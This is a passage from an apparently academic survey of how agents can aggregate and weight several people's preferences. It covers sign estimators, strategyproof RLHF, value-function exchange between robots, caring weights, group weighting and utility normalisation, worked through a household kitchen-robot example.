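*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the bias in standard training another way. It assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, and that the differences between the compared options follow a normal distribution. Standard training then recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their answers, so people with stronger preferences count less. On a given pair, someone equally likely to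 pick either option has a variance of 0.25, while someone who picks the same option 95% of the time has a variance of 0.0475, about a fifth as much.

The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, changes only the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. It chooses the scores that put options in the same order as people did in as many comparisons as possible. In effect, it follows the majority on each pair. This gives the correct ranking if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, because two options with equal averages would then split the answers evenly, and raising one average would tip the majority towards that option.

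With the three kitchens, the sign estimator ranks the hot oven first, because the majority agrees with the average on every pair. It fails in two other cases, where the population isn't symmetric. It still rejects the Pell Grant, which most users vote against. It also fails in the example Aouad and colleagues use to introduce the problem, where 70% of people value an option at 1 and the other 30% value it at $-M$. If $M$ is 10, the average is −2.3. But people answer with some randomness, so about 51% of the answers favour the option, and both the standard method and the sign estimator choose it.

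Real populations may not be symmetric, so the simulations are more informative than the theorem. Using simulated personas calibrated to real users, and without imposing symmetry, Aouad and colleagues found that the sign estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, a useful gain for a small change to the code. But the robot also has to decide whether a better kitchen is worth three extra steps, and it can't do that from a ranking of the kitchens alone.

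### When noise looks like disagreement

No method can recover the average value people place on an option from anonymous comparisons in every case. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two options, one of which is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, the other option is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In a second population, it is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Both populations split their answers 50/50, so any algorithm must return the same scores for both, even with unlimited data.

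The same split would appear if nobody cared and everyone answered at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat random error as another kind of hidden context. This is convenient for their theorem, but the designer may be unable to tell disagreement between people from inconsistent answers. Suppose each student answers once, anonymously, and 70% of the answers favour the low shelf. The data would be the same whether 70% of the students always prefer it or every student slightly prefers it and answers inconsistently. In the second case, the Bradley–Terry model puts the gap at 0.85 points for everyone.

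Asking each student twice would help show whether the students disagree or just answer inconsistently. If they disagree but are consistent, all of them repeat their first answer. If they all have the same preference and answer independently each time, only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% do. The test is imperfect because a student may remember her first answer or make the same mistake again. It also requires a record of which answers came from the same person, even if only under a code number.

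Somebody still has to supply the robot's list of value functions and their probabilities, and single anonymous answers are compatible with many different lists.

### Learning a few groups

One way to build such a list is to assume that people fall into a few types and learn the types from their answers. Aouad and colleagues caution that the data often don't determine a unique mixture of types and these methods often need repeated answers from each person.

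In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) collect such answers in more detail than usual. They assume that members of a society largely agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. Each person compares pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and says which one better serves each value, such as safety or thrift, and which they prefer overall. The algorithm learns one reward function per value, shared by everyone, and sorts people into groups, each with its own set of weights on the values.

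Suppose the robot can throw away rice of uncertain age. Compared with keeping the rice, throwing it away scores 1 for safety and −1 for thrift. A group that gives safety a weight of 0.8 and thrift 0.2 values throwing it away at 0.6, and a group with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 values it at −0.4. The method also learns a policy for each group, and that policy's expected return from each state could serve as the group's value function. If 30 of 40 students belong to the first group, the designer has two value functions with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

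Using more groups matches people's preferences better but may produce near-duplicate groups. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure how well the groups' preferences match those of their members, averaged over everyone, and how much the two most similar groups differ. Because the first measure is an average, misrepresenting a rare type of person barely changes it. If one student in a hundred has an allergy and her group misrepresents every one of her preferences, the score drops by only 0.01. The weights for each group also have to add up to 1, so the method can represent groups with different priorities but not a group that has more at stake overall.

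### Judging others by one's own reward

An agent doesn't need questionnaires if it assumes that others want what it wants. Bussmann and colleagues did this in 2019 by having an agent imagine that it had swapped places with another. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses what other agents actually do and experience. Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it observes, what it does and what happens next. It then applies this model to the other agents' observations and actions, and keeps a running total of each one's predicted reward. The agent uses these totals in a standard social preference, such as wanting others to do well on average or disliking large inequalities.

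In the Escape Room game, for example, an agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever. If three of the five agents pull at the same time, a door opens and gives 10 points to everyone standing at it. Ordinary learners never pull the lever because doing so only benefits others. A self-referenced agent learns from its own exits that the door is worth 10 points, and uses that value when another agent reaches it. The best of these learners reach the highest possible total, 17 points per episode, without access to anyone else's reward.

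The agents in that game have the same reward function, which is the condition under which projection should work. Mohamed and colleagues relaxed this condition in another game. In Clean Up, agents earn points by eating apples, which stop growing unless an agent cleans a river. Two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 and the others at 1. Self-referenced agents still shared the points more evenly than agents that could observe everyone's true rewards. With benevolent preferences, the poorest agent earned 101 points instead of 1, and with inequity aversion it earned 224 instead of 117.

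This doesn't show that projection is harmless when people differ. None of the learners, even those with access to the true rewards, gave more apples to the agents that valued them more. Misjudging an apple's value could therefore make little difference, and Mohamed and colleagues say the test doesn't show whether projection would mislead an agent that does act on such differences. The agents also differed only in how much they liked apples, since all of them liked apples to some degree. An agent's model of its own reward can't predict rewards from events it has never been rewarded for, such as contact with peanut dust.

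Projecting a value function is riskier than projecting a reward, because the agent has to predict the other's future as well as judge the present. Some agents added their own value function, applied to another agent's next observation. This helped inequity-averse agents when everyone could see the whole map. When each agent saw only a small window around itself, it ruined cooperation in Clean Up, where inequity-averse agents with access to the true rewards collected 573 apples without the value function and none with it. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the value function was evaluating parts of the map from positions in which the agent had no experience. A household robot would face a similar problem, and would first have to work out what the student can see.

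### Asking for the value function

If the next user is another robot, there may be no need to guess. Many reinforcement-learning agents learn a value function as part of their training, and they can transmit it. Gomez Andreu, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Leave It Better Than Found*, built a method on this, which they call Policy Adaptation via Value Exchange (PAVE). A leader works in a space and then hands it over to a follower that trained separately. The follower sends its value function once, and the leader adjusts its plan while it works so as to maximise

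$$\frac{J_L - J_L^{\min}}{\Delta J_L} + \alpha\,\bigl(1-\beta(s)\bigr)\,\frac{V_F(s) - J_F^{\min}}{\Delta J_F}.$$

$J_L$ is the leader's expected return, $V_F(s)$ is the follower's value for the state $s$ in which it will find the space, and $\alpha$ is a caring weight, which they set to 4. Without $\beta$ and the scaling, this is the reward from Alamdari and colleagues with a single value function that has probability 1. The scaling uses the lowest return and the range of returns from 200 trial runs of each robot's original policy, so that both terms normally lie between 0 and 1. This scaling is a convention for comparing the two robots' points.

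The filter $\beta$ limits the use of the value function in unfamiliar states. A value function can be badly wrong about states missing from its training, and a leader looking for high values may steer into them. Gomez Andreu and colleagues measure the average distance from $s$ to the five nearest states in a sample from the follower's training. If the distance is within the range of 95% of the training states, $\beta$ is 0 and the leader uses the value in full. If it is beyond the range of 99.9%, $\beta$ is 1 and the leader ignores the value.

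The table shows how often the follower succeeded in five simulated tasks, in per cent.

| Task | Leader ignores the follower | Value function, no filter | Value function and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile base positions an arm | 32.7 | 93.8 | 81.2 |
| Moving an obstacle | 45.8 | 84.7 | 83.6 |
| Warehouse | 99.3 | 58.3 | 99.8 |
| Warehouse, centre pickup impossible | 49.8 | 32.5 | 89.9 |
| Warehouse, centre pickup unfamiliar | 85.4 | 73.9 | 98.2 |

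With the filter, success rose by 27.9 percentage points on average and by 48.5 at most, and the leader's own success rate did not fall. Without the filter, sharing the value function gave worse results on all three warehouse tasks than ignoring the follower, because the follower's function gave high values to places where no handover was possible and the leader relied on those values. The filter was a disadvantage in the arm task, where the estimates for unfamiliar states happened to be useful but the leader discarded them.

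The researchers also ran 20 paired trials with two real robots. The leader had to move a box that stood in for a table and reach virtual dirt underneath, and the follower then had to get through a narrow passage. The follower succeeded in 6 of 20 trials when the leader ignored it and in 14 of 20 with PAVE. Friction made the box behave differently from the simulated one, so the result doesn't depend on a perfect model of the physics. However, 20 trials are too few to estimate the size of the gain precisely.

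Much of this depends on the follower being a robot. A student has no stored value function to send, so the designer would have to reconstruct one from her answers or behaviour, which brings back the problems with comparisons. The designer also can't run her policy 200 times to find her lowest return, or sample the states in which she learned what she likes. Gomez Andreu and colleagues also assume that the follower's policy is fixed and its starting condition is known, but a student may or may not arrive hungry, and she may change her plans when she sees the kitchen. In their tests, the leader serves one follower at a time. They suggest a weighted combination of value functions for several possible followers, but leave this to future work.

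The caution about unfamiliar states also applies here. If students have only answered questions about tidy kitchens, the scores for a flooded one are guesswork. But the filter would need changing before it could protect people. It replaces the follower's term with 0, the scaled value of the worst return in the trial runs. That corrects a value that is too high, as in the warehouse. But if a state is much worse than anything in those runs, its scaled value is below 0, and the filter would raise it to 0, hiding how bad the state is.

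### Why people may exaggerate

PAVE also assumes that the follower is honest. Gomez Andreu and colleagues note that a malicious follower could lead the leader to create dangerous conditions. A person who isn't malicious might also misreport her values if she notices that doing so benefits her.

Suppose four students tell the robot how much they would gain if it left the window open. One would gain 2, and the others would each lose 1. The average is −0.25, so the robot shuts the window. If the first student says 4 instead of 2, the average becomes 0.25, and the robot leaves the window open. She gains 2, and the others lose 3 in total.

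People can misreport their preferences even when they only compare options and don't give numbers. Suppose five students rank three places for a pan. Three rank the low shelf first, the high shelf second and the hob last. The other two rank the high shelf first, the low shelf second and the hob last. Under a Borda count, an option gets one point for each option a student ranks below it, so the low shelf gets 8 points, the high shelf 7 and the hob none. If the two students who prefer the high shelf pretend to rank the low shelf last, it drops to 6 points and the high shelf wins. Because preference learning ranks options by Borda count, Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that the people who label data for chatbots may have the same incentive to misreport.

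Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how much damage this can do and whether a better method could prevent it. They call a method strategyproof if nobody can expect a better result by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others answer. They examined two existing methods, one that maximises the average and one that protects the worst-off person, and found that neither is strategyproof. For the first, they construct a case in which a single dishonest person makes the outcome almost as bad as it can be for the group by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

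Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ people, no fully strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average welfare, however much data it has. They show that a strategyproof learning method would also give a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, such a rule must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. That person may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, or the two options may be worthless to everyone. For twelve students, the guarantee is at most a twelfth. This is a worst case, and ordinary groups may do much better.

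The researchers therefore use a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each person's preferences separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median for each feature. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable estimate within the margins. In the window example, the median is −1 whether the first student says 2 or 4, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. Some incentive to lie remains because the estimates are uncertain, but it shrinks as each person answers more questions, provided the questions cover all the policies the agent might choose. The result also approaches the best average as the number of people grows, if the number of answers from each person grows fast enough.

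These guarantees require that the agent can adjust every feature independently within its range. A kitchen robot often can't, because putting a pan on the low shelf means not putting it on the high one. The median also ignores the intensity of people's preferences, even when it is real. If eleven students each gain 1 from leaving peanut dust on the counter and the twelfth, who is allergic, loses 15, the average is about −0.33 but the median is 1, so a robot that follows the median doesn't wipe the counter. The method also estimates each person's preferences separately, so the designer has to record who gave each answer.

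## Giving persons and groups different weights

A designer who records who gave each answer can keep a separate distribution of possible value functions for each student, and she can then decide how much each student counts. Alamdari and colleagues give a second formula for this purpose. Every person or group has a number $i$, and the agent itself is number 1:

$$r'(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal,} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal.} \end{cases}$$

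Here $V^{(i)}_j$ is one guess at person $i$'s value function, $P(V_{ij})$ is the probability that the guess is right, and $\alpha_i$ is that person's caring weight. The inner sum is the person's expected value under the agent's beliefs about her. The distribution is indexed by person because each value function in it belongs to a particular person.

### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose an action lowers the agent's own reward by $c$ points and raises person $i$'s expected value by $g$. Leaving discounting aside, the action is worthwhile when

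$$\alpha_i\, g > \alpha_1\, c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{c}{g} < \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_1}.$$

The ratio of the two weights determines how much of one party's reward the robot will trade for another's. If the robot's own weight is 1 and a student's weight is 3, the robot will give up almost three of its own points to gain the student one. Similarly, if two students have weights of 3 and 1, the robot takes a point from the first only if the second gains more than three. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves these ratios unchanged, so Alamdari and colleagues could fix the agent's own weight at 1 in all their experiments and vary only the others. In a variant that rewards the agent for keeping other people's tasks possible, they describe the weight as a "budget", meaning the most negative reward the agent will accept for that purpose.

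The formula sums over people instead of averaging, so the robot does more for forty students than for two without any change to the weights. However, the designer needs a list of the residents.

The sum also includes the agent, which may use the kitchen again. If everyone else's weight is 0, the agent plans only for its own return, as in Krakovna and colleagues' simpler future-task method.

### How a weight can pass for a probability

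The indexed formula looks richer than the unindexed one, but under a weighted sum the two can produce exactly the same reward. Let $A$ be the total of the weights in the sum, and suppose that none of them is negative and at least one is positive. Multiplying and dividing by $A$ gives

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s') = A \sum_i \sum_j q_{ij}\, V^{(i)}_j(s'), \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_i\, P(V_{ij})}{A}.$$

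Each person's probabilities add up to 1, so the $q_{ij}$ add up to $\sum_i \alpha_i / A = 1$ and form a probability distribution. The right-hand side is therefore the unindexed reward with $\alpha_2 = A$. Weights and probabilities enter the reward only as products, so a designer can give a student three times the weight without listing her as a separate person. The designer triples the probabilities of her value functions, divides all the probabilities by their new sum, and multiplies $\alpha_2$ by that sum.

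This is convenient for a designer who has already settled on her weights and won't learn anything more, but it causes trouble once new evidence arrives. In the pan example, the high shelf is worth −10 to a short student and −2 to a tall one, and the low shelf is worth −2 to a short student and −3 to a tall one. Two houses have two students each, and the robot is unsure how tall they are.

| | First student | Second student | Pooled chance of "short" | The same, once the first student proves tall |
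|---|---|---|---|---|
| House A | weight 3, 80% likely to be short | weight 1, 10% likely | 62.5% | 2.5% |
| House B | weight 2, 62.5% likely | weight 2, 62.5% likely | 62.5% | 31.25% |

The weights add up to 4 in both houses, so at first the pooled lists are identical. The high shelf totals 4 · (0.625 · (−10) + 0.375 · (−2)) = −28 and the low shelf totals −9.5, so the robot uses the low shelf in both. Then it sees the first student take a plate from the top of a cupboard and concludes that she is tall. In house A, the totals become −8.8 for the high shelf and −11.9 for the low one, so the pan should move to the high shelf. In house B, they become −18 and −10.75, so the pan should stay on the low shelf. A robot that had stored only the pooled lists could not work out which answer was right, because the lists and the evidence were the same in both houses.

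Economists have a similar difficulty when they try to infer beliefs from choices. Drèze describes a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores as a storm builds. A decision theorist who studies the sailor's bets on the weather can recover only the product of how likely he thinks he is to lose his mast and how much money would matter to him if he did. Tomorrow's forecast helps separate the two because it changes the probability but not how much money would matter to him. But the theorist also needs to know how the sailor would choose if he could take on extra crew, which would change the odds of losing the mast in a storm.

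*State-Dependent Utilities* adds that a probability inferred from choices is unique only relative to which outcomes count as constant. The paper concerns a single person's choices, but a designer makes a comparable assumption if she treats a point for one student as equal to a point for the other. She would then read the pooled list as a 62.5% chance for each student, and in house A she would be wrong about both.

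### When evidence should change the weights

Updating the pooled list directly can cause a worse problem than getting stuck. Suppose an allergic student has a weight of 4, her flatmate has a weight of 1, and the robot is certain of both value functions, so the pooled probabilities are 0.8 for the student's and 0.2 for the flatmate's. The robot then finds an open jar of peanut butter, which the flatmate would leave out with a probability of 0.5 and the student with a probability of 0.05.

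If the program treats the list as guesses about one unknown user, it multiplies each probability by how well that guess predicts the jar. This gives 0.8 · 0.05 = 0.04 and 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1, so the allergic student's share falls from 80% to 29%. The jar is good evidence about who was last in the kitchen, but it is no reason to give the allergic student less weight. With the indices, the robot would not change either weight, since it has learned nothing new about what either student values.

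*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a setting in which the weights should change as the agent makes observations. The agent acts for two people who hold different beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for the other, with each person judging by their own beliefs. Assuming the agent may also choose between policies at random, Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is optimal, for some pair of weights, in a single combined problem. In that problem, a hidden coin flip decides whose beliefs and utilities apply, and the weights are the probabilities of the two outcomes. The agent therefore updates the weights as it would any other probabilities, and the person whose beliefs better predicted its observations gains priority.

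In their example, Alice and Bob will share a cake. Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20, and none at 0. If a robot always splits the cake, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 · 30 = 27. With equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, so giving her the whole cake scores 27 and splitting it scores 20. No fixed pair of weights can produce this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake, and if it is outside that range, the robot gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

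In effect, Alice and Bob have made a bet that both accept beforehand because each expects to win. The students have made no such bet, because the probabilities in the indexed formula are the robot's own beliefs about them, and it applies the same beliefs to everybody. Critch and Russell show that when the people an agent serves agree about the world, their weights stay fixed. There would again be a reason to shift the weights if the students supplied value functions that already contained conflicting predictions, for example about whether anyone will need the oven tonight.

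Any rule that depends on each person's total also needs indices. Keeping the leftover rice, rather than throwing it away, is worth 6 to a student who plans to eat it and −2 to one who needs the pot. In one flat, each of two students is equally likely to be either kind. In another, the robot knows that there is one of each. With a weight of 1 per student, the pooled list is split equally between the two kinds in both flats, and keeping the rice has a total value of 4. But in the first flat each student can expect 2, while in the second one student gets 6 and the other −2. Alamdari and colleagues suggest an alternative that rewards the agent for the expected value of the worst-off person. With that reward, the robot would keep the rice in the first flat and throw it away in the second. The reward can't be computed from the pooled list, because the list is the same for both flats.

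### The garden and the fence

Alamdari and colleagues (2024) tested the indexed formula in a gridworld where a learning agent, Alice and Bob all try to reach the same exit and lose one point per step. The shortest path runs through Alice's garden, and she loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. The learning agent goes first and gives both itself and Bob a weight of 1. If it gives Alice a weight of 0, it cuts through the garden. With a weight of 1, it walks around. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, and Bob then has to walk around too.

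The experiment covers only these three weights, but arithmetic gives a fair idea of what happens between them. Suppose that Alice, whose weight is $w$, loses 20 points each time someone crosses the garden, that Bob takes the short path unless there is a fence, and that the detour adds $d$ steps.

| | Agent's loss | Bob's loss | Alice's loss | Weighted total if $d = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 0 | 0 | 40 | −40$w$ |
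| Detour | $d$ | 0 | 20 | −4 − 20$w$ |
| Detour and fence | 50 + $d$ | $d$ | 0 | −58 |

The detour becomes worthwhile when 20$w$ exceeds $d$, so for a detour of four steps Alice's weight only has to exceed 0.2. The fence becomes worthwhile when 20$w$ exceeds $50 + d$, so her weight has to exceed $2.5 + d/20$, which is 2.7 for the same detour. This second threshold lies between 2.5 and 3 for any detour of up to ten steps, so the tested weights of 1 and 10 fall on either side of it, as expected.

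At a weight of 10, the agent counts one of Alice's points as much as ten of its own or ten of Bob's. Bob loses four steps because of the fence, even though his weight is unchanged. Without the weights, the three of them lose 58 points in total with the fence and 24 with the detour alone, so the fence protects the garden but increases their combined loss by 34 points. With five walkers behind the agent instead of one, the fence would spare Alice a loss of 100 points and add 70 to the others' losses, so any weight above 0.7 for Alice would justify it.

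The formula counts only what Alice can expect from the final state onwards, but the agent tramples the flowers before reaching that state. The formula would therefore count Bob's trampling but miss the agent's, unless the final state records the agent's damage and Alice's value function responds to it.

### When more weight lowers the total

The same arithmetic explains why the learning agent's behaviour changed at weights of 1/90 and 1 in the Minecraft-like experiment with a shared key. The agent picks the policy with the highest total, which is its own score plus the weight times the other's score.

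| What the agent does | Own score | Other's score | Total at weight 0.005 | At 0.5 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key away | −24 | −123 | −24.6 | −85.5 | −270 |
| Returns the key | −25 | −33 | −25.2 | −41.5 | −91 |
| Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −33.1 | −45.5 | −83 |

Two policies tie when the weight on the other person equals the agent's loss from switching divided by the other person's gain. That weight is 1/90 for returning the key and 8/8, or 1, for letting the other person go first.

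Alamdari and colleagues report that in all their formulations the agent's own reward stayed the same or fell as the weight rose, while the others' stayed the same or rose. For an agent that optimises perfectly for one other person, this has to happen. Suppose policy 1, with own score $x_1$ and other's score $y_1$, is best at weight $w$, and policy 2 is best at a higher weight $w'$. Then

$$x_1 + w\,y_1 \ge x_2 + w\,y_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_2 + w'\,y_2 \ge x_1 + w'\,y_1.$$

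Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives $(w' - w)(y_2 - y_1) \ge 0$, so the other person does at least as well under policy 2 as under policy 1. The first inequality then implies that the agent does no better under policy 2.

At a weight of 1, the agent maximises the sum of the two scores, so a higher weight can only leave that sum unchanged or lower it. In the table it stays at −58. In another run, the agents took turns, and the first could also leave extra wood at the factory for the second, losing 12 points by doing so. Alamdari and colleagues trained the agent separately for 700 weights between 0 and 7. Any weight above 0 made it return the key, at little or no loss to itself. At high weights it also carried materials for the other agent, and the pair's average reward fell. For example, if the wood saved the second agent four steps, and we count only the 12 points, the first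 agent would start to bring it at a weight of 3, leaving the pair 8 points worse off.

Weighting the unindexed average by the number of people it covers maximises the total of everyone's points. A weight of 7 is therefore too high to maximise the total when one student comes next, and much too low when forty do. This assumes that everyone's points measure the same thing. A designer may also deliberately accept a lower total to protect someone with a special claim.

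*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) still uses a single caring weight, but adds the weighted term to the learned value of each action instead of to the reward, so the agents don't have to share their rewards. The weight can be zero or any positive number. One of the paper's examples is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 each, mutual defection is worth 1 each, and a defector gets 5 from a cooperator, who gets 0. Against a cooperator, an agent that counts the other's payoff with weight $w$ values cooperating at 3 + 3$w$ and defecting at 5, so it cooperates if $w$ is above 2/3. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 5$w$ and defecting at 1 + $w$, so it cooperates if $w$ is above 1/4.

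### Weights for groups

An index can also stand for a group, such as everyone on one floor of the residence. The three floors might have 24, 12 and 4 students, with each floor's value function being the average of its residents' functions. If every floor has a weight of 1, each student on the smallest floor has a weight of 1/4 and each student on the largest has a weight of 1/24, a sixfold difference.

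The result also depends on how the designer divides people into groups. If she lists the largest floor as two corridors of 12 and gives each corridor a weight of 1, the total weight of those 24 students doubles. The robot will take twice as many steps for something they all want, even though the students and their preferences haven't changed. If the two corridors want opposite things, the extra weight largely cancels out, so splitting a group benefits it most when its members agree.

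Weighting each group by its number of members removes this effect. A group's size times its average value is the sum of its members' values, so the total is the same whether the designer treats 24 people as one group or as two groups of 12.

*Demographic Pluralism* compares three such schemes for a related task, predicting how a population will answer a survey question from predictions for its demographic groups. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) weights groups by population share, equally, or by an "inverse" rule that favours small groups. For $n$ groups with population shares $w_i$, the inverse rule gives group $i$ the weight

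$$\frac{1 - w_i}{\sum_\ell (1 - w_\ell)} = \frac{1 - w_i}{n-1}.$$

Voting theory offers a compromise between counting groups and counting members. In a two-tier system, such as a council of states, each representative casts one vote for whatever the majority at home prefers. As *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) recounts, Penrose showed that weights proportional to the square root of each group's population give all voters equal influence, provided they vote independently. The table shows all four schemes applied to the three floors. The last column gives the combined share of the 24 students after the designer splits their floor in two.

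| Weight | Floor of 24 | Floor of 12 | Floor of 4 | The 24 students after a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per member | 60% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Square root of size | 47% | 33% | 19% | 56% |
| Per group | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Inverse | 20% | 35% | 45% | 47% |

The split affects the inverse rule most, because each half gets more weight than the whole floor had before. The rule is also extreme with only two groups, where it swaps their shares and would give 90% of the weight to a minority of 10%.

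Group boundaries can shift unintentionally. For a survey question asked in Belgium about Germany's influence in the European Union, *Demographic Pluralism* forms groups from combinations of age, gender, education and religion. Leaving out religion would merge many of these groups. If weights were assigned per group, parts of the population with many religions would then lose influence to parts with only one.

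The square-root rule, which weights each group by the square root of its size, suits the reward formula poorly, despite its appeal as a compromise. It works for councils because a representative's vote is all or nothing, and one voter's chance of deciding the group's own vote shrinks only with the square root of the group's size. When a group's value function is an average, one member's effect on it shrinks in direct proportion to the group's size, so giving everyone equal influence requires weighting each group by its number of members. A designer who still wants to favour small groups would need a different argument.

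Weighting groups by their number of members doesn't guarantee that a small group ever gets its way. If the largest floor houses more than half the residents and each of them gains a point from loud music every evening while everyone else loses one, a sum weighted by population favours the music every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a stronger requirement for methods that choose among options at random. The method must choose each group's favourite option with a probability of at least some fraction of the group's population share. When that fraction is 1, a group with 10% of the population gets its favourite at least 10% of the time. A second requirement limits how much influence a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, and the limit depends on the group's share.

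### Negative weights

The formula lets a designer choose a weight below 0, which makes the agent gain when the person loses. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) places attitudes toward others on a scale. At 1, an agent values others' welfare as much as its own. At 0, it ignores their welfare, and at −1, it values harming them as much as it values its own welfare.

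An agent with a weight of 0 may do great damage, but only where the damage helps with its task or saves it effort. An agent with a negative weight will give up some of its own reward to cause harm, and the weight sets how much it will give up for a given amount of harm. If the key were already in its place and hiding it would lose the agent one point and the other agent 90, any weight below −1/90 would make the agent hide it.

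Alamdari and colleagues mention a harmless use of a negative weight. A deer eats the plants in a vegetable garden, and a negative weight on its ability to do so gives the agent a reason to build a fence. They attach the weight only to that activity. A negative weight on the deer's welfare as a whole would also reward the agent for letting it starve in winter. If the plants were valuable enough, a positive weight on the gardener would also lead the agent to build the fence, without giving it any reason to harm the deer.

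They also warn that someone could deliberately use the caring weights to reduce other people's wellbeing or ability to act, and that individual weights can make unfair treatment as systematic as fair treatment. In the indexed formula, a negative weight is at least visible next to the person's name. A pooled list can't contain negative probabilities, but a designer can get the same effect by reversing the sign of a value function. If Alice's function gives −20 points when someone tramples her flowers, the reversed function gives +20. Someone inspecting the list would see an ordinary entry with a positive probability, and could mistake it for the values of a neighbour who likes trampled gardens.

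## Putting values on one scale, now and over time

A caring weight means nothing until someone fixes the unit of the values it multiplies. In the indexed formula of Alamdari and colleagues, a person enters the agent's reward only through the product of her weight and her value, and

$$\alpha_i V_i(s) = \frac{\alpha_i}{2}\cdot 2V_i(s).$$

Doubling a student's numbers and halving her weight therefore doesn't change what the robot does. Two designers could give the same student weights of 3 and 300, scale her numbers to compensate, and build robots that behave identically. A resident who sees in the settings that everyone has a weight of 1 can't conclude that the robot treats everyone equally.

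A person's choices don't fix the unit either. The standard way to put numbers on preferences, which comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to ask about gambles. If a student is indifferent between finding the pan on the low shelf and a coin toss between the high shelf and the hob, the low shelf lies halfway between the other two on her scale. Enough such questions determine the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes on her scale. But if the numbers $u$ fit her answers, so do $2u$ and $2u + 7$. The factor of 2 doubles her influence, while the added constant is fairly harmless, since it cancels out whenever the robot compares two final states that it would reach at the same time.

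### Robbins's doubt and Harsanyi's reply

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish a common unit for comparing different people's satisfaction. He told of an official in India who explained to a Brahmin that everyone's happiness should count equally. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins had no sympathy with this claim but could think of no test that would disprove it. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was an ethical assumption, which economists were free to make but should not present as a finding.

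John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that people constantly compare satisfactions by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. He accepted that nobody can check the result directly, but argued that if two people are alike in everything observable, there is no reason to suppose that they differ in how much they feel. If they do differ observably, psychology can in principle estimate how that difference affects their satisfaction. Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal comparisons of the good*, also treats the problem as one of limited knowledge rather than impossibility.

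Harsanyi's argument answers the Brahmin fairly well, since the Brahmin offered no evidence for his factor of ten. The argument is less helpful to a designer who needs a number. She can reasonably assume that two healthy students mind a dirty hob about equally, but comparing an allergic reaction with a missing pan takes medical knowledge and a good deal of judgement, which the students' choices among kitchens won't supply.

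### Equal ranges and equal variances

She can instead put everyone on one scale by convention. Range normalisation sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the rule of summing these values from weakened versions of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting. Karni and Weymark later derived the same rule by extending Harsanyi's axioms for a weighted sum. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that critics have attacked 0–1 scales almost as often as others have used them.

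Variance normalisation gives every person's values the same spread over all the options. To do this, the designer divides each person's values by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) tentatively prefer this method in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

The two conventions can give different results even in a small case. Suppose the robot can leave the kitchen in four ways, and Alice and Bob value them as follows:

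| | A | B | C | D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Total with equal ranges | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 0 | |
| Total with equal variances | 2.35 | 2.12 | 2 | 0 | |

Alice's and Bob's values both already have a range of 1, so range normalisation doesn't change them and the robot chooses B. Alice's values vary less than Bob's because she values three of the four options almost equally. Equalising the variances makes one of her points worth about 1.17 of his, and the robot chooses A. It would also choose A at any other exchange rate above about 1.05.

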